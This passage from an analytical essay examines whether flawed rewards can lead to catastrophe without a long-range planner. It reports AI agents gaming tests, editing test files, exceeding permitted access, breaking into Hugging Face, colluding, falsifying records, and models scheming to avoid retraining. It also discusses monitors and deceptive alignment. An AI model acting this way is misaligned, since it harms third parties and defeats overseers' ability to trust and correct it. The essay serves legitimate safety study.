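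Kulveit and colleagues say that society could drift away from human interests even while each AI system does what its local instructions specify. The misspecified objective then belongs to an institution, such as a company pursuing profit, rather than to any single AI. Profit has been a tolerable proxy for human welfare partly because the customers were also the workers. If companies no longer need human customers or workers, profit may stop tracking human welfare.

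Gradual disempowerment also supports the convergence claim without depending on instrumental convergence. If machines were faster and cheaper than people, a company that maximises profit, an army that maximises readiness and a website that maximises viewing time would all replace people with machines. People would then lose influence everywhere at once, even if no system sought power. This holds for any measure that machines can raise more cheaply than people can. It wouldn't hold for a measure that includes people by definition, such as the number of court cases decided by human judges, as long as somebody enforced that definition.

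### Safety work that only looks good

AI companies are handing over more of their own research to AI systems, including research on how to make AI safe. Redwood Research argues that this could end badly even if the systems are only trying to pass inspection. Research that makes AI more capable is fairly easy to check by running an experiment and seeing whether the scores go up. It is much harder to check whether a safety plan will work on a system that doesn't exist yet. The same AI workers might therefore speed up capability research while producing safety research that merely looks sound, a result Redwood Research compares to a Potemkin village.

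A fitness-seeker would do this because it cares only about what somebody might measure. But a system could also produce such work because training gave it little feedback on questions that are hard to check. Neither system needs goals that extend beyond the report it is writing.

Suppose half of all safety plans are sound, and reviewers approve 95 per cent of the sound ones and 10 per cent of the unsound ones. An approved plan then has about a 90 per cent chance of being sound. If AI systems get so good at presentation that 80 per cent of unsound plans pass, the chance drops to about 54 per cent. Reviewers who went by past experience would still believe it was 90 per cent, so they would have no reason to correct anything. Adding AI reviewers wouldn't help if they had the same weakness.

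Many different proxies for research quality could produce the same false confidence. But false confidence does no great harm until developers rely on it to build or release something dangerous. The other routes to catastrophe that Redwood Research describes involve an AI or a person gaining power. Poor safety work would make those routes easier to take, but they would still need a planner. It could lead to catastrophe without one only if the danger it failed to detect were itself something like gradual disempowerment.

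Redwood Research adds that sloppy AI work might even help if safety depended mainly on human researchers having more time, because it could slow AI development. It also suggests that a small amount of carefully graded training on safety research might greatly improve a system's work in that area, since a system that mainly pursues high scores should adapt quickly to a better test. Someone would still need to be able to tell good safety research from bad.

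### Whether people would notice and resist

Most people would presumably object to losing control of their society. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for leaving this out. Their accounts include only feedback loops that make matters worse, and treat people as onlookers. Disruptive machines have provoked organised resistance before. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In recent years, unions in the creative industries have gone on strike over the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise.

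Jedlička also doubts that AI will spread evenly. The European Union, China and the United States have different laws and economies, so a uniform slide into global disempowerment looks unlikely. A country that moved more slowly could see what had gone wrong elsewhere.

These are good reasons to expect resistance but weaker reasons to expect it to succeed. Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. Earlier machines also left people other work to do, which preserved some of their bargaining power, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to differ in this respect. Some of the forces Jedlička describes would also work against correction. Workers and investors who depend on AI companies might defend them, and early choices can become very hard to reverse. Jedlička also concludes that major social conflict is possible, perhaps set off by the mere expectation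 of advanced AI.

Competition between countries means that one that limits automation alone can fall behind. Suppose two economies start at the same size. One limits automation and grows by 2 per cent a year, and the other grows by 8 per cent. After 20 years the cautious country's economy is less than a third the size of its rival's, which may leave it unable to defend itself. If both agree to the limits, neither falls behind. Noticing the problem is therefore not enough, because the people who want an agreement have to secure it while they still have something to bargain with.

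Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. According to a course summary by Aalborg University, they expect its effects to unfold over decades and think existing institutions are sufficient to keep people in control. They distinguish between inventing a method, using it in products, and getting those products widely adopted. Turning a model that does well on tests into a useful product takes time, and people and organisations take longer still to adapt to it.

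If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace, most proxy failures will appear in limited deployments first, and people will have time to fix them before a whole economy depends on the systems. They favour resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from many kinds of harm, and warn that drastic measures against uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Kasirzadeh fears the loss of resilience, so both sides want to protect it.

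oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects to the step from slow effects to the conclusion that AI is like earlier technologies. The effects may be gradual only at first. The essay nevertheless concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about how recognisable the labour market will be in 2035.

Kulveit and colleagues' scenario is already gradual, so a slow pace doesn't rebut it. They disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether institutions would keep serving people who were no longer needed. Electrification is no test of this, because electrified factories still employed workers. Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements that would help, such as AI's share of national income and the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make. Slow change would give people time to collect these figures and act on them. If institutions were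 just as responsive to people where AI did most of the work, that would be strong evidence for the optimists' view.

### Whether the planner has only moved

A long-range planner may still be present in the form of an institution, because companies and states plan ahead even if their software doesn't. A company may build a factory that takes 20 years to pay for itself, and lobby against laws that won't take effect until after the next election. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest that automated states might optimise for their own persistence and power. The systems in Christiano's account may not be simple tools either. One comment on the discussion summary is headed *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*.

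Delayed reforms offer a way to test how much these institutional planners contribute to the loss of control. Suppose every company and every AI cared only about the current month. A government could pass a strict law that took effect in three years, and none of them would spend anything to stop it. When the law came into force, they would resist only if resisting benefited them that month. Real companies fight such laws years in advance. Long-range planning by institutions therefore explains a good part of why people might fail to correct a bad proxy, even if every AI is myopic.

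However, competition can partly replace foresight. Companies that happen to spend money on politics may survive more often than those that don't, even if nobody planned it. Krueger and colleagues found something similar in small experiments, where selection among learners trained only on immediate reward spread a habit that benefited them later. A population of short-sighted companies could come to behave as if it had planned to weaken its regulators. This would probably take longer than planning because many companies would have to fail first, and the delay would give people more time to respond.

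The four accounts therefore make a good case that people could lose control even if no AI had long-range goals, but a weaker case that this could happen if no person or institution had them either. If the foresight lies in companies and states, training every AI to be myopic would leave the danger largely in place. Critch recommends both giving AI systems strong preferences against pushing people aside and reducing the competitive pressure.

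### Whether slow harm amounts to catastrophe

A world in which people are rich but have little influence might not sound like a catastrophe. Christiano says there would be genuine disagreement about whether it was bad, and that human values would survive as one force among many. The second half of his essay describes how this world could suddenly become much worse if training has produced AI systems that seek influence for themselves. During a crisis, such as a war or a serious cyberattack, these systems could stop cooperating, and people would lose control completely.

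Permanent powerlessness would be a catastrophe even if people lived comfortably. Kulveit and colleagues think extinction could plausibly follow, because people need a lot of land and energy that automated industries could also use. They quote a later estimate by Critch of a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually hand over control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. This estimate is a personal judgement rather than the output of a model, and few of the steps behind it are easy to quantify.

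Whether the loss of control is permanent depends mainly on whether the automated economy can maintain itself. If it still needed people to repair power stations or run mines, those people could refuse to work, and the rest of society would regain some of its bargaining power. If machines could do all of this work, as in Critch's network of companies, nobody could win back influence by refusing to work. People would then have to rely on laws that other institutions no longer had much reason to obey, or on force against automated police and armies.

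## What reward hacking in current systems shows

Most of the evidence so far has come from theorems, small simulations and imagined futures. Since 2025, researchers have also studied capable AI systems that cheat on realistic tasks, and in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents broke into another company's computers during a test. These cases are good evidence of how much harm a flawed measure can cause within a short task, but they tell us less about whether the systems have goals that outlast the task.

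### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often language models cheat on programming tasks. The tasks come from two existing sets, LiveCodeBench, which contains short problems, and SWE-bench, which contains repairs to real software projects. Each task has a written specification and automated tests. The researchers changed the tests to contradict the specification and told the models to follow the specification. For example, if the specification says a function should return 2, a test might check for 3. A program can pass only by violating the specification, so the pass rate is the cheating rate.

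OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected answer was wrong, and on 54 per cent of those in which the tests contradicted each other. On LiveCodeBench tasks with one wrong answer, it cheated only 2.9 per cent of the time. Some models edited the tests against instructions. Others wrote programs that recognised a particular test and returned the output needed to pass it. More capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

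Stricter instructions greatly reduced cheating. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time under looser instructions and 1 per cent under the strictest, which told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. The same change cut the cheating rate of o3, another OpenAI model, from over 85 to 33 per cent. On SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues also tried letting models flag a task for human attention and quit. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent, but Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less.

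*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with hidden loopholes, including one with a flawed proxy and another with a chance to tamper with the reward. Language models trained on these games by reinforcement learning often learned to exploit the loopholes, although nobody had told them to.

None of this cheating requires a goal beyond the current task. People who think misspecification is dangerous by itself can point to how hard the cheating was to catch. Language-model monitors detected 86 to 89 per cent of it on LiveCodeBench but only 42 to 65 per cent on SWE-bench, where the models also cheated more. People who think catastrophe requires a planner can reply that clearer instructions and a way to quit removed most of GPT-5's cheating. The models also gained nothing that would help them resist correction later.

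### When cheating hides what a system can do

Cheating can also spoil the measurements people use to judge how dangerous a system is. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure the task horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's standard figure for this is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The test had over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

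METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. The model's result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated task horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
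|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None reported |

Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the middle estimate is very uncertain. Counting cheating as failure underrates a model that could have done the task honestly, while counting it as success overrates a model that couldn't. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates reliable. It relied instead on other test scores and the general trend in AI progress, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

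This is Goodhart's law applied to a safety measurement. If a developer tightened its safeguards once a model's task horizon passed 40 hours, the first and third scoring rules would lead to opposite decisions. The model could cause this without intending to, just by cheating on the tasks it was given.

METR nevertheless took some reassurance from the fact that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model misbehaving in internal use, including attempts to get another copy to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR saw this as a sign that OpenAI would also detect something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. It might worry more if future models seemed to misbehave much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Those who expect proxy failure to remain correctable can cite how openly the model cheated. Their opponents can answer that "no detected cheating" is another proxy, and that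 training or selecting models to meet it may produce models that hide their cheating better. METR also thinks that current models' limited abilities do more than their alignment to prevent a catastrophic loss of control.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious case began in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests hacking ability. Each agent must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, to prove that it succeeded. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

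Three outside investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), later spent six days at OpenAI examining what happened. They found, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave one another messages on an internal server. Between 8 and 13 July the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

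The trouble started with tasks that the agents couldn't do. ExploitGym's creators estimate that, by accident, 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and expected an automated scorer to check the record of their work and disqualify any flag obtained the wrong way. They spent days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI was not running, and attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of finding out how the scorer worked.

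Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 as having a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 per cent, and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30 per cent. These figures are rough because the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications carefully and relied for their analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part. OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on the search for solutions.

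The later investigation found that agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One went on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This contradicts an early report in Fortune (2026), which said in July that the AI didn't know it was hacking. Fortune also quoted a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

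Carreira's remark is better supported. One agent had a credential that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but it declined to do so on ethical grounds. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because that would be social engineering. But Wijk and colleagues found that such concerns rarely limited what the agents did.

### Unauthorised access in the service of a short task

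The break-in is good evidence that seeking power doesn't require a goal about the distant future. The agents were trying to pass a test that would be over within days, and they sought credentials, internet access and control over other computers because these might help. They took about 30 hours to get from finding working Hugging Face credentials to running their own code on the company's servers. Power that can be gained this quickly can be worth seeking even for a system with only short-term goals.

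Training had rewarded similar behaviour on a smaller scale. OpenAI describes an agent that had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make its time stamp show a particular date. The site had no way to set the date, so the agent took full control of the machine and changed the date. In another exercise, an agent had to recreate a program it wasn't allowed to see, and found a way to copy the original. Both agents earned a reward. OpenAI's review found that cheating increased over the training runs that led to the incident, and that agents probed forbidden infrastructure more often as one of these runs went on.

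OpenAI also gave the agents different limits on how much reasoning they could do, and those with higher limits were more likely to commit misconduct by using the message board. This fits the claim that the harm from a flawed measure grows with optimisation pressure. But agents with higher limits also had more time to come across the board, so the result doesn't show whether they used it more because they tried harder or because they ran longer.

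The incident is a weak test of instrumental convergence, which is a claim about agents whose objectives differ much more than these did. Hundreds of agents with different tasks pursued the same intermediate aims, but all of them were trying to get a pass from what they took to be the same scorer, nearly all were copies of one model, and they read one another's plans. A better test would be whether agents with unrelated work, such as translating contracts and designing bridges, also seek credentials when they have had no contact with one another.

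### Cooperation between agents

Redwood Research had expected selfishness to make fitness-seekers less likely to cooperate, but it gave little protection at Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent joined in. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person to what others were doing, and none did so. A selfish agent might have reported the others for a reward, but nobody had offered one.

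Some agents also took risks for the others' benefit. Several tried to bring down the program they were supposed to break into, to see whether a modified version would replace it. If it didn't, they would almost certainly fail their own task. Others set up scripts to send information about the scorer to the message board after they had submitted their work, when the information could no longer help them.

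The agents often had little to lose from these sacrifices, because those that had already seen a calculated flag thought the scorer would disqualify them. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." OpenAI had also trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and believes that the habit carried over to improvised channels. The cooperation may therefore reflect a trained habit of helping other agents rather than a larger purpose.

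Some of the agents acted to bring about results that would arrive after their own run had ended, which doesn't fit a system that cares only about the reward for its own episode. A developer who assumed that every agent would stop caring about results once its run ended would have been wrong. As far as the evidence shows, however, the agents' concern extended only to other agents' runs in the same test, over a period of days.

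### What the investigation leaves open about lasting goals

Wijk and colleagues report no attempts by agents to keep their access for later use or to protect themselves from retraining, either of which would have made a goal that outlasted the test easier to recognise. The agents put a lot of work into falsifying records of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contain small tests of a method for doing so. But the reasoning the investigators saw was about deceiving the automated scorer. Agents also evaded security systems that blocked their next step, but they rarely considered how to avoid detection by people.

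This is only moderate evidence that lasting goals were absent. The investigators couldn't question the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it. They were not asked to find out how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. Their inquiry stopped at 13 July, and OpenAI reports that agents compromised more of its own infrastructure later. The investigators add that their AI assistant tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, which may have made the account too charitable.

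It is also hard to tell from a test run whether an agent has long-range goals. An agent that wanted lasting influence and an agent that wanted only to pass the test would both try to understand the scorer. Telling them apart would require a situation in which the two goals called for different actions.

### How long correction took

OpenAI's slow response to its agents' behaviour is a problem for the view that people will fix proxy failures in time. According to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent using a message board around 26 May and also found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and decided they didn't need to stop the run. On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents made the internal server unavailable. OpenAI replaced the server, blocked the weaknesses it had found and restarted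 the tests on 7 July. The agents began using a new message board the next day.

A failure can continue for weeks even if no system plans to stop people from correcting it. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and began to contain it on 20 July, about eight weeks after its staff had first seen a message board. The agents had made little effort to hide from people in that time. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders had not recognised how significant the communication between agents was.

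OpenAI regards the incident as an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software that accompany its commercial products reduced the models' tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. This is encouraging, but it may not be enough for a company that runs millions of agents. If one agent in 100 misbehaved without the added protection, a 100-fold reduction would still leave 100 misbehaving agents in every million.

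One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot". A commenter suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator can all help it do so. The two readings are compatible. People who think a flawed measure is dangerous enough by itself will find the simpler explanation more alarming, because it means that several hundred agents committed a serious intrusion without any grand ambition. Those who think catastrophe needs a long-range planner will give more weight to how the incident ended, with Hugging Face revoking the agents' credentials, OpenAI shutting down the research model, and people still in control of both companies.

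### Consistent and erratic failures

A system that pursues a wrong goal should fail in the same direction each time, whereas a confused system should fail in many different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which kind of failure dominates by giving models the same task many times and splitting their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

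Suppose a delivery robot should stop at a mark, and on two attempts it stops 3 metres and 1 metre to the left. Its average miss is 2 metres, so the squared bias is 4. Each attempt is 1 metre from that average, so the variance is 1. The total error is 5, and variance makes up 20 per cent of it, a share called the error-incoherence. A second robot stops 3 metres to the left and then 1 metre to the right. Its total error is also 5, but the squared bias is 1 and the variance is 4, so its error-incoherence is 80 per cent. The first robot behaves more as if it were aiming at the wrong spot.

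The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, on SWE-bench and on questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were also more incoherent, although about as accurate, so the extra time that harder questions take is not the only reason for the pattern.

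Greater capability didn't reliably make failures more consistent. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were equally or less coherent, though that trend was noisy. When small networks were trained to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function step by step, bias fell faster than variance as network size increased, which suggests that the networks learned the right objective before they could pursue it steadily.

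Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This supports the view that long-range planners are hard to produce by accident, because seizing and keeping power would take a long series of actions toward the same end.

The result applies less well to misspecified rewards. The researchers believe their tasks contained no meaningful misspecification. They worry that consistent error would come to dominate as models improve if the training objective were badly wrong, because a more capable model would more reliably do what its training rewarded. Their measure could also miss reward hacking. They defined error on SWE-bench by how far a program fell short of passing every test, so a program that passed them all by cheating would count as having no error.

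Groups may also be steadier than their members. Averaging several independent attempts reduces variance but not bias. Averaging four attempts would reduce the second robot's variance from 4 to 1 but leave its squared bias at 1. Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging is often impractical for actions in the world, which people can't always undo and repeat. But agents can correct one another in other ways. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents switched to the attack only after a second agent had reproduced the first agent's method and posted it. Their individual reasoning was often muddled, and many of their projects failed, but the group pursued the same aim for days.

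*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested how long a single agent can keep to an aim, by giving agents an explicit goal and then exposing them to pressure towards competing ones. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) in the hardest setting. All the models drifted to some extent, and drift correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns in the text as it got longer. Many of the Hugging Face transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so newer agents may keep to an aim for longer, although other agents were constantly reminding them of it. In both cases the agents' aim came from a task people had set, so neither shows whether a system can carry a goal of its own from one task to the next.

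## Whether training on flawed rewards produces long-range goals

If catastrophe requires a long-range planner, the dispute is then about whether training on flawed rewards tends to produce one. If it does, a misspecified reward could still be enough for catastrophe, because training on it could produce the planner.

### Goals that reach beyond training

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue that capable systems will probably learn "broadly-scoped goals", which apply over long periods, on large scales or in unfamiliar situations. They say a system has a goal if it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to outcomes it favours. They expect systems that plan this way to become more common because planning makes good use of limited data and helps most when actions have consequences much later.

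Their main reason for expecting broad goals is how networks generalise. InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model, learned to follow instructions in English and then also followed them in French, which suggests that it had learned a general notion of obedience. A more advanced system might apply that notion to tasks much longer than any in its training. Broad goals may also be more likely because they are simpler, since "follow instructions up to a particular time step" adds a condition to "follow instructions". *Non-myopia stories* applies this to its stamp collector, which earns a reward at the end of each day, and for which "maximise stamps indefinitely" is a simpler goal than "maximise stamps until 11:59 pm today".

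The simplicity argument is stronger for a goal like collecting stamps than for a goal like following an instruction. A system can always collect more stamps, so that goal never ends unless it has a deadline. An instruction such as "translate this contract" ends when the translation is done, and a system whose only goal is to carry it out has no reason to influence what happens next year. Nobody knows which kind of goal is simpler for a network, and Cross and colleagues' work on fragile proxies implies that the answer depends on the language in which the network represents its goals.

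There is some direct evidence that a language model can plan beyond the end of an episode. In a 2025 revision of their paper, Ngo and colleagues cite an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues in which Claude models explicitly did so to stop training from changing a goal they had learned. That goal was long-range in the relevant sense, but Ngo and colleagues don't attribute it to a flawed reward.

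They do explain how wrong goals could come to be associated with high reward. If supervisors often reward answers because of their own false beliefs, a system may learn to be convincing instead of truthful. A system may also come to pursue the mechanism that delivers the reward, such as the number a supervisor records. Or it may come to value resources for their own sake, because gathering them helped in many tasks. Only the first of these requires a misspecified reward, so correcting the reward would remove some of the danger from planners but not all of it.

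### What hard tasks demand

Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, start from projects people will want done, on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project. Nobody knows the steps of such a project in advance, so people can describe success only by its outcome. The obstacles are also varied and new.

They define a consequentialist goal with a formula:

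MI(actions; g | later state of the world) ≤ ε

Here g records whether the goal was achieved, MI is mutual information (how much knowing one thing reveals about another), and ε is a small number. Once an observer knows how the world turned out, learning which actions led there reveals almost nothing more about whether the goal was met. A cake-baking system whose goal depends only on the finished cake fits this definition, but one whose goal includes following the recipe doesn't.

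Barnett and Gillen argue that a system able to do hard tasks must largely work out its responses as obstacles appear, because this takes much less computation than preparing for every possibility. Suppose a project has 20 stages and one of ten obstacles appears at each. There are then 10^20 possible sequences, far too many to store a plan for each. But the argument depends on the obstacles interacting or being new. If the system already knew the obstacles and could deal with each one separately, 200 stored responses would be enough.

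Training then has to give this planner the right goal, and Barnett and Gillen think that feedback on behaviour is much too imprecise for that. Suppose trainers punish a system for stealing while it learns to make money. It may learn to make money honestly, or it may learn to make money and to reject actions that look like stealing. Either system would behave the same way in training, but the second might later hire someone else to steal. Training might also instil a false belief, such as that tampering with a checking program never works, which would keep the system honest until it discovered the truth. A system that runs a factory might come to value influence over employees for its own sake, because gaining influence had always helped the factory.

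This is a good argument that systems built for very long projects will be long-range planners. A goal about the outcome of a three-year project extends far enough into the future to make power worth having, even if the system has no goals beyond the project's end. But the long horizon comes from the project, not from any fault in the reward. Barnett and Gillen say their scenario could occur even if people knew exactly what to tell the system to do. They also accept that systems can safely do simpler useful work, such as writing fairly simple code.

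A commenter on *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe*, the online version of the report, objects that capable agents need not combine a pure outcome goal with fixed constraints. A goal could instead refer to a concept that the system keeps refining, partly from human feedback. The factory manager might then treat its early idea of "running the factory well" as provisional. Whether training would produce this kind of goal is as uncertain as whether it would produce the dangerous kind. Barnett and Gillen think it plausible that their report contains mistakes that would dramatically change its conclusions.

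### Playing the training game

Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, gives the flawed reward a larger role. In her story, a company called Magma trains a model called Alex with human feedback on many difficult tasks until it can do scientific research by itself. She assumes that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that this way of training keeps working as models grow, and that developers take only basic precautions against a takeover. She adopts the assumptions about racing and precautions as a starting point for discussion, not because she believes them.

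Human judges make systematic mistakes, so in many situations Alex earns more reward by deceiving them. Because Alex also understands how its training works, it scores best by always appearing safe and deceiving people where that raises its score, which Cotra calls playing the training game. This does limited damage in the laboratory. After deployment, many copies of Alex change the world faster than people can follow, and people lose control of what the copies do. Alex can then do better by seizing control of its rewards and preventing anyone from taking them back than by pleasing the judges.

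The errors in the reward matter here because they let Alex earn more reward by deceiving people. Magma, not these errors, makes Alex a planner, and does so deliberately because a model that can pursue long-term, open-ended goals is more useful. In the last step, Cotra argues that control would serve Alex whether it wanted reward or something else, but that holds only if Alex's motives extend far enough ahead for control to be useful.

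### Why training might spare a patient system

A far-sighted system with a wrong goal has a reason to behave well during training, because training would change the goal if it misbehaved. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Suppose the stamp collector in *Non-myopia stories* prefers blue stamps but earns reward for stamps of every colour. If it cares only about today, it passes up good opportunities to collect other colours, so it scores badly and training alters its preference. A collector that cares about the distant future collects every colour for now, so that it keeps its preference and can act on it later.

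How patient it must be depends on how long it has to wait. Suppose that each step of collecting only blue stamps is worth 1 to the system, that doing so once in training removes the preference, and that ten steps of training remain. Acting on the preference at once is worth 1. Waiting, and then collecting blue stamps for ever, is worth:

γ^10 / (1 − γ)

Waiting is better when the discount factor γ exceeds about 0.835, which corresponds to an effective horizon of roughly six steps. With 1,000 steps of training left, the system would need an effective horizon of about 190 steps for waiting to be better.

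Training could therefore remove wrong goals from systems that pursue near-term outcomes but leave them intact in systems that pursue long-term ones. Ngo and colleagues warn that broad wrong goals may keep earning high reward even where narrower versions would earn little. But a system must first come to pursue long-term outcomes. *Non-myopia stories* suggests that gradient descent, the method that improves a network by many small adjustments, might cause this, because lengthening a system's time horizon could be easier than correcting its objective.

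The stamp example shows a difficulty with this suggestion. If the system starts with no concern for the future, raising its effective horizon from one step to three changes nothing, because waiting still isn't worthwhile. The score doesn't improve until the horizon passes six steps, so training wouldn't reward smaller increases. The threshold is less sharp in real networks, and other parts of training may make a system patient. Still, training seems more likely to preserve a far-sighted goal that already exists than to create one in this way.

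### Foresight without deception

An agent can come to plan over a longer horizon without having a hidden goal. In another example from *Non-myopia stories*, a coding agent adds one feature to a product in each episode, and a person scores the feature by guessing how many users it will attract. The agent can score well by forecasting user numbers itself and choosing features accordingly. It then selects actions based on their predicted effects long after the episode, even though it receives each reward immediately.

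Farquhar and colleagues deliberately do something close to this in MONA, where an overseer's approval stands in for later benefits. The danger depends on whether the agent cares about the users or about the score. An agent that has come to care about the users might want to defend the product next year. An agent that wants only the score has no reason to do that, though it will misreport its forecast if that impresses the judge. The two would behave alike as long as the judge's guesses were good.

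A language model could also pick up long-range goals by imitation. If a user asked it how Elon Musk would run a business, a sufficiently faithful simulation would include his long-term ambitions. These goals would last only as long as the simulation, unless the model acted on them in ways that outlasted the conversation. A short-sighted system might also serve long-range aims through trade, for example if somebody offered it stamps today in return for a guarantee of payment tomorrow. One commenter ranked bias towards simple goals as the most likely of the post's routes to long-range behaviour, and trade as the least likely.

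### Why training might not produce long-range goals

One argument against expecting training to produce a long-range planner is that such a planner needs unnecessary extra reasoning. Redwood Research compares a system that simply seeks reward with a schemer, which seeks reward only as a means to some long-term goal. The schemer also has to keep track of whether good behaviour still serves that goal. If this extra reasoning never changes how the schemer behaves during training, it has no effect on the schemer's score and may disappear.

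Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope make a related argument in their essay *AI is easy to control* (2023), which is that gradient descent can adjust every part of a network, so it can improve performance by repurposing circuitry that a secret plot would occupy. They also point out that developers can inspect and alter a network's internals to a greater extent than anyone can with a human brain.

The argument is strongest when a schemer's reasoning about its distant goal goes unused. If the schemer behaves well because it works out on every task that doing so serves that goal, reward reinforces the reasoning. If it reaches that conclusion once and then behaves well out of habit, the reasoning might fade. Redwood Research adds that this might leave a system that still has the goal of remaining in use but has lost the original reason for it, which would be less far-sighted than a schemer but still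 hard to detect.

Cotra replies to a broader form of this optimism in the essay's *Appendices*. She argues that anyone who expects a powerful model not to play the training game is in effect claiming to know a particular way in which gradient descent consistently falls short of the best score. She would want researchers to predict such shortfalls correctly many times before relying on one. That is a fair demand of anyone who wants to count on a model being safe. But her own prediction also needs testing, since systems often miss the highest-scoring strategy because they never try it.

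Turner sets out his revised view, that rewards shape a system without specifying its goal, in his 2022 post *Reward is not the optimization target*. A commenter on *Non-myopia stories* applies this view to the stamp collector, saying that training would produce a system that repeats the kinds of behaviour that collected stamps in the past, not one that compares every possible action by how many stamps it would bring. Another commenter answers that a planner would beat this system because it can foresee a change and adapt before losing any reward. The first commenter replies that planning does better only if its predictions are accurate enough, nothing in the environment exploits its errors, and there is no simpler habit that works better and is easier to find.

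Planning's advantage over habits probably varies by task. Habits can handle a fixed set of exercises, but are less useful for a research project full of surprises. Turner's point undercuts the assumption that a trained system will want reward, but some of the danger remains because the system might want something else. The reward function would then be a poor guide to what that was.

### Selecting for patience

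Developers test a system after training it, and if they find cheating, they train it again. Redwood Research warns that this can make matters worse by removing short-sighted reward-seekers, which are easy to notice, and leaving systems that hide their motives in order to stay in use.

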